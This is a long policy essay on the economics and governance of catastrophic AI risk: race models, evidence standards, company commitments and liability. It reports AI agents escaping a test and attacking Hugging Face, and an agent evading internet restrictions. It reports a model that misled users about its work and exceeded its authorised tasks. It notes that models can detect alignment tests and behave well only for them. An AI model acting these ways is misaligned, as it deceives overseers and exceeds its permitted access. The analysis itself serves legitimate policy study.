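The model in *The AI Dilemma* also leaves out two obvious possibilities, that society could pause to make AI safer and that the economy could grow without AI. Houlden's extension adds both, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk. In 2025 he corrected an error in his code and found that a pause was the best choice under some assumptions.

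In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its annual output to address a roughly 0.3% risk of death. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of output every year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios Jones considered, spending at least 1% of output (about $300 billion a year for the United States) was justified, even with no weight given to future generations.

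Some arguments for preventing extinction rely on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, point out that following such arguments would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today, so democratic governments cannot use them as a guide. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending to prevent catastrophes.

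Still, funding prevention differs from restricting companies. In a plain-language account of Jones's work written for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) describes the aim as moving money from the AI race into safety research. A person could accept Jones's numbers and conclude that governments should fund more research without restricting development.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) focuses on waiting to learn, which is not the main subject of either of Jones's models. In the model, businesses in many sectors decide whether to adopt a new technology while society gradually finds out how dangerous it is. The best path is usually to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technological growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because there is more to lose from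 having a more powerful technology everywhere before its dangers are known. Businesses adopt too quickly when some of the damage falls on others.

Acemoglu and Lensman had misuse in mind, and their model covers the use of a technology, not the training of ever more capable versions. It supports caution about loss of control only if the resulting damage would be similar to the damage they model. Slow adoption also delays the discovery of a technology's faults if people find them mainly by using it. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto who also studies how people learn about harms, finds that liability and other measures that apply after the fact often work better than advance restrictions. His finding is a good reason to let people use a product whose faults they can correct, but it offers little help with a disaster that nobody can recover from.

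### The objection that nobody knows the probability

All of this assumes that somebody can say something useful about p. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can, because each of the usual ways to justify a probability fails for extinction caused by AI.

Insurers use past cases to predict car accidents, but there are no past cases of AI causing extinction, or of anything much like it. Astronomers can use the laws of physics and counts of small impacts to estimate the risk from large asteroids, but there is no comparable theory of how AI development will go. Estimates of the risk from AI therefore depend on the judgement of individual forecasters, who disagree widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at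 3%, while the median for people with a strong record of forecasting other events was 0.38%. After the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other, the highest quarter of the experts' estimates were at least a hundred times the lowest quarter of the forecasters'.

A forecaster's good track record doesn't help much in judging their estimates of very rare events, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with a thought experiment. They compare a forecaster who always knows the true probability with one who is just as good but never gives a figure below 1%. The second greatly exaggerates the danger of one-in-a-million events, yet with a standard scoring method it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

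They also object on political grounds, arguing that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Expressing a guess as a percentage does not make it less controversial. They would accept policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, but they reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

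In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, one reader questioned how they could be confident that restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it. The reader agreed that policies should do some good if the risk is low, but added that they should also do so if it is high. This seems right, and it makes the essay's test for a good policy more balanced.

Another response is that a government does not need a precise probability. In a comment on Gary Marcus's blog, a researcher who models AI risk suggested starting with the decision and working out how high the probability would have to be to change it. In the earlier example, a government only needs to know whether p is above 0.2%. Both medians from the tournament are above that, although the comparison is not exact, because they cover extinction up to 2100 and p covers any permanent loss of control over a shorter period. A $1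 trillion pause would be justified only if p were above 10%, and both medians are far below that. So the response works well for cheap measures but badly for expensive ones, which is fairly close to Narayanan and Kapoor's own position.

There is also more evidence now than when they wrote. They complained that hardly anything could change a forecaster's mind about AI, but the break-in at Hugging Face gave people a reason to change their minds about whether agents can escape a test and attack real targets. That evidence is still far from enough to estimate p, and Uuk and colleagues did not attempt an estimate in their review of the laboratory evidence.

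A second reader raised a problem that also affects r. Policymakers need to know how much a rule would change the risk compared with what would happen without it. For climate change, they can at least imagine a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. But AI companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that follow instructions, so it is unclear what making no effort to reduce the risk would look like.

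Much of the remaining disagreement is about who has to prove their case. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on people who want restrictions, because restrictions limit freedom. But a developer that takes a small chance of causing a disaster also imposes that risk on people who never agreed to it. Better forecasts would not settle whether the restrictions or the risk needs the stronger justification.

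### How much evidence to require

Researchers who want policy to follow the evidence also disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should help produce evidence. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require more openness from companies and protect outside researchers who look for faults.

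In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell respond to calls to wait for more evidence before regulating. They agree that evidence is indispensable but warn that too high a standard leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. They also note that calls for more evidence were commonly used to delay regulation of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They think regulation should first aim to help people find and study the risks.

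The two papers largely agree on what to do first, but they leave the harder problem of what to do about a danger that researchers cannot demonstrate safely. A government that insists on proof may get it only from the disaster itself, but if it required no evidence, it could justify almost any restriction with an imagined scenario. The best answer is probably to demand more evidence for measures that are more burdensome or harder to reverse. For example, a duty to report incidents needs much less evidence than a ban on training new models.

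### How much time waiting would leave

Waiting makes sense only if researchers can learn enough before the systems become much more dangerous. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. If that pace continues and a government spends two years studying the problem and drafting a law, the models will improve on these tasks about as much in that time as they would have in four years at the earlier pace.

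The estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. At those speeds, the government's two years would bring between 2.6 and 6 years of progress at the earlier pace. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. Chan and Huamani add in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the speed-up may not extend to messy tasks that are hard to grade.

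METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the current speed-up in AI progress. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, mostly by assisting human researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Since overall progress is only about twice as fast, either they are overestimating the benefit or other parts of the work are slowing progress.

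It is unclear whether the pace will keep increasing. METR saw no significant bottleneck to further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times and is not confident about them. The blogger TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help, less than a year away. That is a lot to conclude from one company's benchmark scores, especially as METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. But the upper end of METR's range is already serious, because METR wrote in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) that a threefold increase in the pace of AI progress might mean that AI was transforming research and could soon transform the rest of the economy.

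Doubling AI progress does not necessarily double the risk, and AI may speed up safety research too. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities work, which would have helped show whether safety work was keeping up. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

More time may also teach researchers less than they hope. In METR's *Notes* for November 2026, Girit, Hariharan and Shor compared 19 tests of alignment with 36 tests of ability. They found that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds, often because the situation looks fake or the task looks like a trap. A model that can detect an alignment test can behave well just for the test, so a good result is weaker evidence than it used to be.

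Even when evidence exists, outsiders may not see it. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

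The second reason is serious, but secrecy also makes waiting more dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR also said that the public version of Anthropic's report understated how much progress was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anyone who relied on that version in August would have thought there was more time than there was. TheZvi wants Congress to subpoena the full evidence, which would let lawmakers examine it without publishing the details that McCandlish wants to keep from competitors.

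## Why might competing companies not manage the risk themselves?

A government that waits for better evidence relies on the companies to be careful in the meantime. They have some reason to be, since a company that loses control of its systems could ruin itself. Premise 4 is that competition nevertheless leads them to do too little. The case for it draws on textbook economics and on what the companies have said and done, and these two sources don't always support the same conclusion.

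### Who pays for a disaster

Loss of control over frontier AI could create an enormous externality, which is a cost that an activity puts on people who have no part in the decision and are not compensated. Anthropic's public share sale in November 2026 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. That is roughly the most its shareholders can lose on their shares, so in a disaster that cost the world $100 trillion, they would bear about 1.5% of the loss.

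Suppose that a company of this size runs a 1% risk of such a disaster, and that each $1 billion it spends on safety halves the remaining risk. For society, the first billion prevents an expected loss of $500 billion and the second prevents $250 billion. Spending remains worthwhile up to the ninth billion, which brings the risk down to about 0.002%. But the company counts only the $1.5 trillion it would lose itself. The first billion saves it an expected $7.5 billion, the third saves it $1.9 billion, and a fourth would save it slightly less than $1 billion. The company therefore stops after three, leaving the risk at 0.125%, which is 64 times what it would be if the company spent all nine.

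The company in this example is not reckless. It spends heavily on safety and stops when spending more would cost it more than it gains. Courts could in principle make it pay for harm to others, but it cannot pay more than it owns.

The example leaves out the people who run the company, who would also suffer in a catastrophe. This gives them a reason to be careful that the share price doesn't reflect, though it covers only their own lives and their families'. The example also leaves out the benefits of AI that go to users instead of the company. Because the company doesn't receive these benefits, it might release a good product too slowly. That delay could easily matter more than the risk to outsiders for ordinary software, but it probably doesn't for systems that might cause a $100 trillion disaster, unless the chance of one is tiny.

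### Safety research and safety claims

Some of a company's safety spending helps its rivals. If Google published a reliable way to tell whether a model is lying, every other developer could use it at almost no cost. Economists would call this method a public good because one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. Companies tend to produce too few public goods because each pays the full cost and gets only part of the benefit. A company could keep its method secret, but its rivals' systems would then stay as dangerous as before.

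Companies do share some safety methods. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first safety policy in 2023, and that some companies built filters like its own to guard against biological weapons.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the companies are all "massively underinvesting" in alignment, and that spending more would increase their sales. If he is right, part of the shortfall is a business mistake that the companies could correct without a regulator, and externalities explain only the rest.

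Customers could reward a careful company if they could recognise one, but they can't see much of the evidence. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examined how far outsiders could detect loss of control from public traces, and found that many of the most revealing traces, such as internal records of a model's activity, are not public. A buyer who can't tell whether a company tested thoroughly or only described its testing well has no reason to pay extra for thorough testing.

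Some outside groups grade AI companies on safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. Mistral objected, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that this approach penalises developers who release their models' weights, because their customers can add the safety controls they need. A customer who reads both cannot easily tell who is right.

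### A game between two companies

Competition can make companies less careful than they would like to be. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to develop AI carefully or fast. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company, with A's number first.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B is careful, company A gets a payoff of 3 for being careful and 4 for going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 for being careful and 1 for going fast. A does better by going fast whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, both go fast and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both were careful.

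Even if a company were certain that its rival would be careful, it would still do better by going fast, so trust wouldn't solve the problem. A regulator could solve it by fining companies more than 1 for going fast, because being careful would then be the better choice whatever the rival did.

Now suppose that going fast against a careful rival is worth only 2, perhaps because customers distrust rushed products or because the hurried company is more likely to destroy itself. A does best by copying B. If B is careful, A gets 3 for being careful and 2 for going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 for being careful and 1 for going fast. It is now stable for both companies to be careful, but it is also stable for both to go fast.

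Whether both companies are careful or both go fast depends on trust. If A thinks B will be careful with probability q, being careful is worth 3q to A on average and going fast is worth 2q + (1 − q), so care is the better choice when q is above one half. The companies need only good reason to believe each other, so inspectors who could look inside both and report honestly might be enough, without any threat of punishment.

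Trust is harder to establish among many companies. If one company that rushes can undo the others' caution, a company with five rivals has to trust all five. Even if each rival is 80% likely to be careful, independently of the others, the chance that all five will be is only about 33%.

Real companies also make this choice repeatedly, which can sustain cooperation even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each company stays careful until the other goes fast, and then goes fast permanently. A company that goes fast first gains 1 in that round but loses 2 in every later round, so it has no incentive to do so if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. The threat of retaliation fails if a company can cheat unnoticed or if a single round could decide the whole contest. Automated AI research makes a decisive round more plausible, because the first company to achieve it might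 gain a lead that nobody could close.

Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. He writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Strictly speaking, that describes an assurance game, in which each company would slow down if it trusted the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma the assurance would make no difference, because each company does better by not slowing down, whatever its rival does. However, a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have good reason to talk as if it were in an assurance game, because it gains if its rival slows down.

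Companies in a prisoner's dilemma need a government, or someone else who can punish them, while companies in the second game may need only a trustworthy way to check on each other. Even then, they might need a government's permission. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* points out that antitrust enforcers, who normally try to stop rivals from coordinating, might not allow companies to agree on a pace of development.

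### *Racing to the Precipice*

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, analysed a race with any number of competitors and many possible levels of safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the race depends on five quantities:

- **n** is the number of teams.
- **c** is a team's capability, which is a random number between 0 and μ.
- **μ** (mu) is how much capability matters. When μ is small, the teams are close together and cutting corners can decide the race.
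- **s** is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **e** is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

In a model of the race to build AI, the team with the highest c − s wins, where c is the team's capability and s is its level of safety, so adding safety slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

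Take a team that knows nobody's capability, including its own. If it cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely, at an expected cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

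s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ at 1 and two teams that are bitter enemies (e = 1), each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
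|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between competing teams always increases the danger, and adding more teams usually does too. The exception is when capability matters a great deal to winning and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

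Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. This suggests that published rankings of AI models may add to the pressure. It is not an argument against inspecting how careful teams are, because the finding concerns only information about their capability.

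The percentages depend heavily on the assumption that there is one prize and one winner, so they are not forecasts. AI companies currently sell similar products, and coming second can be very profitable, which is closer to a race with low enmity. That changes if companies expect whichever of them automates AI research first to leave the rest behind. The model's teams also face no customers, courts or regulators, and safety always slows them down, whereas some real safety work makes a product better.

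Another of the model's assumptions favors the companies. No outcome is worse for a team than causing a disaster, so none of the teams is shifting the damage on to outsiders. They still run large risks, because each would rather risk a disaster than let a rival win.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) of a real risk that AI's abilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They said that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to deliberately slow frontier development as a whole.

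AI staff asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the total soon passed 1,200. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

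The signatories disagreed about much else. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in a "deadly race" and must coordinate to slow it down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes some more hesitant comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks a plan is better than a panicked response to a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wants the companies to start designing them voluntarily before the government steps in.

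Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. OpenAI said the world may at some point need to pace AI development, and Anthropic said its own research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the same need. According to a count that Mowshowitz reproduces, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, as did 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. He thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, so the low percentages may be weak evidence of what other employees believe.

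The statement is good evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure described in premise 4. It is weaker evidence about the remedy, since Schulman and Gao could both sign it. Signing also did not commit the companies to anything.

In September, Amodei went further and called on the industry to slow improvements in AI's abilities. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and to have outside evaluators confirm it, but not to stop training. He and Altman both promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down* (2026). This kind of checking could make mutual care stable in the second game, if the evaluators can tell the rivals what they find.

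In Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators suggest that the companies are issuing warnings to win public favour and help write their own rules as they prepare to sell shares. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of human extinction distracts from present dangers such as the military use of AI. Anthropic replied that it has called for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. The argument about share sales is not entirely convincing, because AI stocks fell after the calls to slow down.

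### Anthropic's promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, from 2023, Anthropic's safety policy included a promise to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if its competitors didn't.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments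 "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic cited reasons besides competition. It had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to show that the risk was high either. The company also said that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide, and that the US government had shown little interest in AI safety.

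Under the February policy, Anthropic would still delay in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its own highly capable model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, while Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker than theirs. This resembles the copying strategy in the second game, but the conditions are hard to meet, because a single careless competitor close to the frontier would rule out both.

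The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up AI development, and faster development encourages companies to weaken their commitments further. Armstrong and colleagues described the same process in 2013, with each team cutting its precautions slightly in response to the others. Rivals can't rely on voluntary promises, because a company can rewrite its policy whenever it likes. Anthropic, for example, had revised its new policy three more times by the end of May. One company's change of policy cannot show that such a cycle is under way.

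On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement against the company, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit itself. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart, as well as people who want AI to advance faster. Another, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, said the company was boasting to investors that self-improvement was its competitive advantage.

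Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (The National, 2026). But Amodei had answered similar criticism in October, in a long reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that appears in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Calvin's complaints included the dropped commitment, Anthropic's huge purchases of computing power, and its comment after September's White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place".

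Amodei conceded some mistakes but defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility. He listed steps Anthropic had taken for safety at a commercial cost, such as supporting a California AI law, filtering out biological research that might be dangerous, and delaying its Mythos model. He also described a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible development is possible and rivals follow. He said this works far better if the company is at the frontier.

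Competing companies will all race, however good their intentions, if each believes it has to be in front to be a good influence. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 suggests that this belief has some merit, but every company can reason in the same way.

### The model OpenAI did not release

Companies do sometimes hold back a model despite competition. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model wrote better than its predecessor and handled complex jobs on its own, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*. But in tests it sometimes misled users about what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking first, and used outside tools when that could be risky.

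Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain described safety as a trade-off, because OpenAI wants a model that respects limits but keeps working when a task gets hard.

This counts against the crudest version of premise 4, in which companies always choose speed, but less clearly against the claim that they do too little to manage the risk. An agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is a worse product, so OpenAI may have been protecting its sales as well as the public. The company was also under outside pressure. Florida's attorney general was suing it, and a Senate subcommittee had a hearing on rogue AI agents that week.

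OpenAI's other recent decision is better evidence of restraint. About a week earlier, it had stopped training its most powerful models after an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped even though customers would never have seen this fault. Altman also said safety concerns would delay the company's sale of shares.

### Can customers and reputation do the job?

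The market gives AI companies more reason to manage the risk themselves than their critics often admit. Businesses won't give an agent access to their files or bank accounts if they expect it to ignore instructions, so a safer agent can do more work and earn its developer more money. Employees can also embarrass a careless company. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Anthropic grew into a $1.5 trillion company while presenting itself as the careful AI company.

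Its critics in effect agree that a reputation for safety has commercial value, since they accuse it of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff. But customers who cannot see inside a company reward it for the precautions it appears to take. If appearing careful costs less than taking real precautions, the company with the best publicity may earn the good reputation. Independent evaluators could narrow the gap between appearance and practice, and a careful company would have a commercial reason to give them access.

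Concern for reputation also works best at preventing failures that are common, visible and survivable, so it offers little protection against a permanent catastrophe. Customers have little influence over systems that a company uses only internally. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell. A company can therefore have strong commercial reasons to make its products safe and still take too many risks with models it doesn't sell.

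## Could liability and insurance do the job without a regulator?

If companies ignore harm to outsiders when deciding how careful to be, courts can give them a reason to consider it by making them pay for it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls tort liability America's default way of governing frontier AI. (A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which one party can sue another.) Premise 5 is that payment after the event, even when backed by insurance, cannot replace rules that apply beforehand.

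Suppose a company's agents have a 2% chance of breaking into other firms' computers and doing $1 billion of damage, and a better test environment would remove the risk for $10 million. The company has a financial reason to spend the $10 million only if it expects to pay for the damage, because it then avoids an expected loss of $20 million.

Liability doesn't require officials to know what a good test environment looks like. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, considers this its main advantage over regulation. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, he says that even the leading companies don't know how to build safe systems, so he would rather use liability to leave the problem to the people with the most expertise than rely on a government to write down the steps.

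### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

A company is *negligent* if it fails to take reasonable care and someone is harmed as a result. The victim has to show what reasonable care would have been, which is difficult when experts disagree about it and most of the evidence is inside the company. A negligence claim over the Hugging Face break-in would be easier to prove than most, because OpenAI and outside investigators have published so much about what went wrong.

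*Product liability* makes a company pay for harm its defective products cause. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let such claims proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies, according to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a survey of the field by the law firm Dickinson Wright. But product liability normally applies to things a company sells or distributes, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model OpenAI never released.

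Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite, where a serious risk remains even if everyone takes reasonable care. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that advanced AI meets this definition because its developers say that safeguards will always be imperfect. He concedes that courts have traditionally reserved the rule for physical harm and might not extend it to stolen data.

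Strict liability also affects whether a company runs a system at all. Under negligence law, a company that has taken reasonable care pays nothing for any harm its system still causes, so it has little reason to consider holding the system back. Under strict liability it pays for that harm too, and might decide to wait six months for better safety tools, as Weil hopes.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes strict liability for frontier developers whose models kill at least 100 people, seriously injure 500, cause $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. Victims would not have to prove a defect. The proposal would also cancel contracts that force a developer's customers to cover its liability. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's terms already make business customers "solely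 responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

### Nobody can pay more than they own

Even strict liability can fail to deter a company adequately when the damage would exceed the company's wealth. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in the 1980s as the "judgment-proof problem". Suppose a company worth $500 billion is strictly liable for a catastrophe that would cost the world $100 trillion, and a $1 billion safeguard would reduce the probability of that catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard would prevent $100 billion in expected damage, but it would reduce the company's expected losses by only $500 million, so the company would have no financial reason to adopt it.

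- The world saves an expected 0.001 × $100 trillion = $100 billion.
- The company saves an expected 0.001 × $500 billion = $0.5 billion.

The safeguard is worth 100 times its price, but the company would lose half a billion dollars by buying it, so it declines. Higher damages would make no difference, because victims would collect at most $500 billion even if a court awarded them $200 trillion.

Liability may not even add anything in this case. If the catastrophe itself would ruin the company, its shareholders would lose their $500 billion with or without a lawsuit.

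Some harms may also be too severe for a lawsuit to compensate. Weil calls these "practically non-compensable". His examples are human extinction, disasters that stop the legal system from functioning, and damages too large for the company or an insurer to pay.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's solution is that a company sued over a smaller accident should also pay for having risked a catastrophe. The victim would receive ordinary compensation plus punitive damages, which are payments beyond the harm suffered. These damages would reflect how much uninsurable risk the company took. They would be larger if the precautions that could have prevented the accident would also have made a catastrophe less likely.

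In one of his examples, a system does limited damage, but the way it failed suggests a 1-in-10,000 risk of a million deaths and a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction. At $10 million a life, the first risk adds $1 billion to the damages, and the second, which counts all eight billion people, adds $80 billion. A company that expected an $81 billion bill after a minor accident would have a strong reason to prevent both the accident and the catastrophe.

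Each award would have to be even larger if many risky releases never led to a lawsuit. If only one in ten did, it would need to be $810 billion for companies to face the full expected cost in advance. The company in the earlier example could not pay that, so it would again be judgment-proof. Weil's scheme works better for less extreme risks. Without the risk of extinction, the same calculation gives an award of $10 billion, which a large AI company could pay.

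The damages depend heavily on probabilities that nobody knows. If the chance of extinction were one in ten million, that part of the damages would fall from $80 billion to $8 billion. Weil replies that a jury would have to estimate only the risk the developer should have seen in this system, not the overall risk from AI, and that the nature of the accident would provide some evidence. He adds that errors by individual juries are acceptable as long as juries aren't biased in one direction. This is a reasonable answer for ordinary accidents, where errors show up over time, but nobody could tell whether juries were systematically wrong about one-in-a-million events.

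Existing law is also an obstacle. American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. That limit would defeat the purpose, because Weil wants a large penalty when the actual damage is small. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that courts may struggle to find accidents related to the worst risks, and that the penalties may be too unpredictable for companies to know which precautions to take.

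### Compulsory insurance

Legislators could instead require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. Bengio wants this requirement alongside licences. The victims of an accident would then be paid even if the developer went bankrupt. An insurer would also have a reason to inspect the company and charge it less if its safeguards were good, so the company would benefit from being careful before anything went wrong.

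But insurers have limits too. Weil puts the largest policies at around $10 billion, enough to compensate for about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. An insurer with $10 billion at stake saves only $10 million on average when the chance of a catastrophe falls by 0.1 percentage points, so it would take no more than about $10 million off the premium of a company that bought the $1 billion safeguard. Insurers also have few past AI accidents to help them calculate a fair price.

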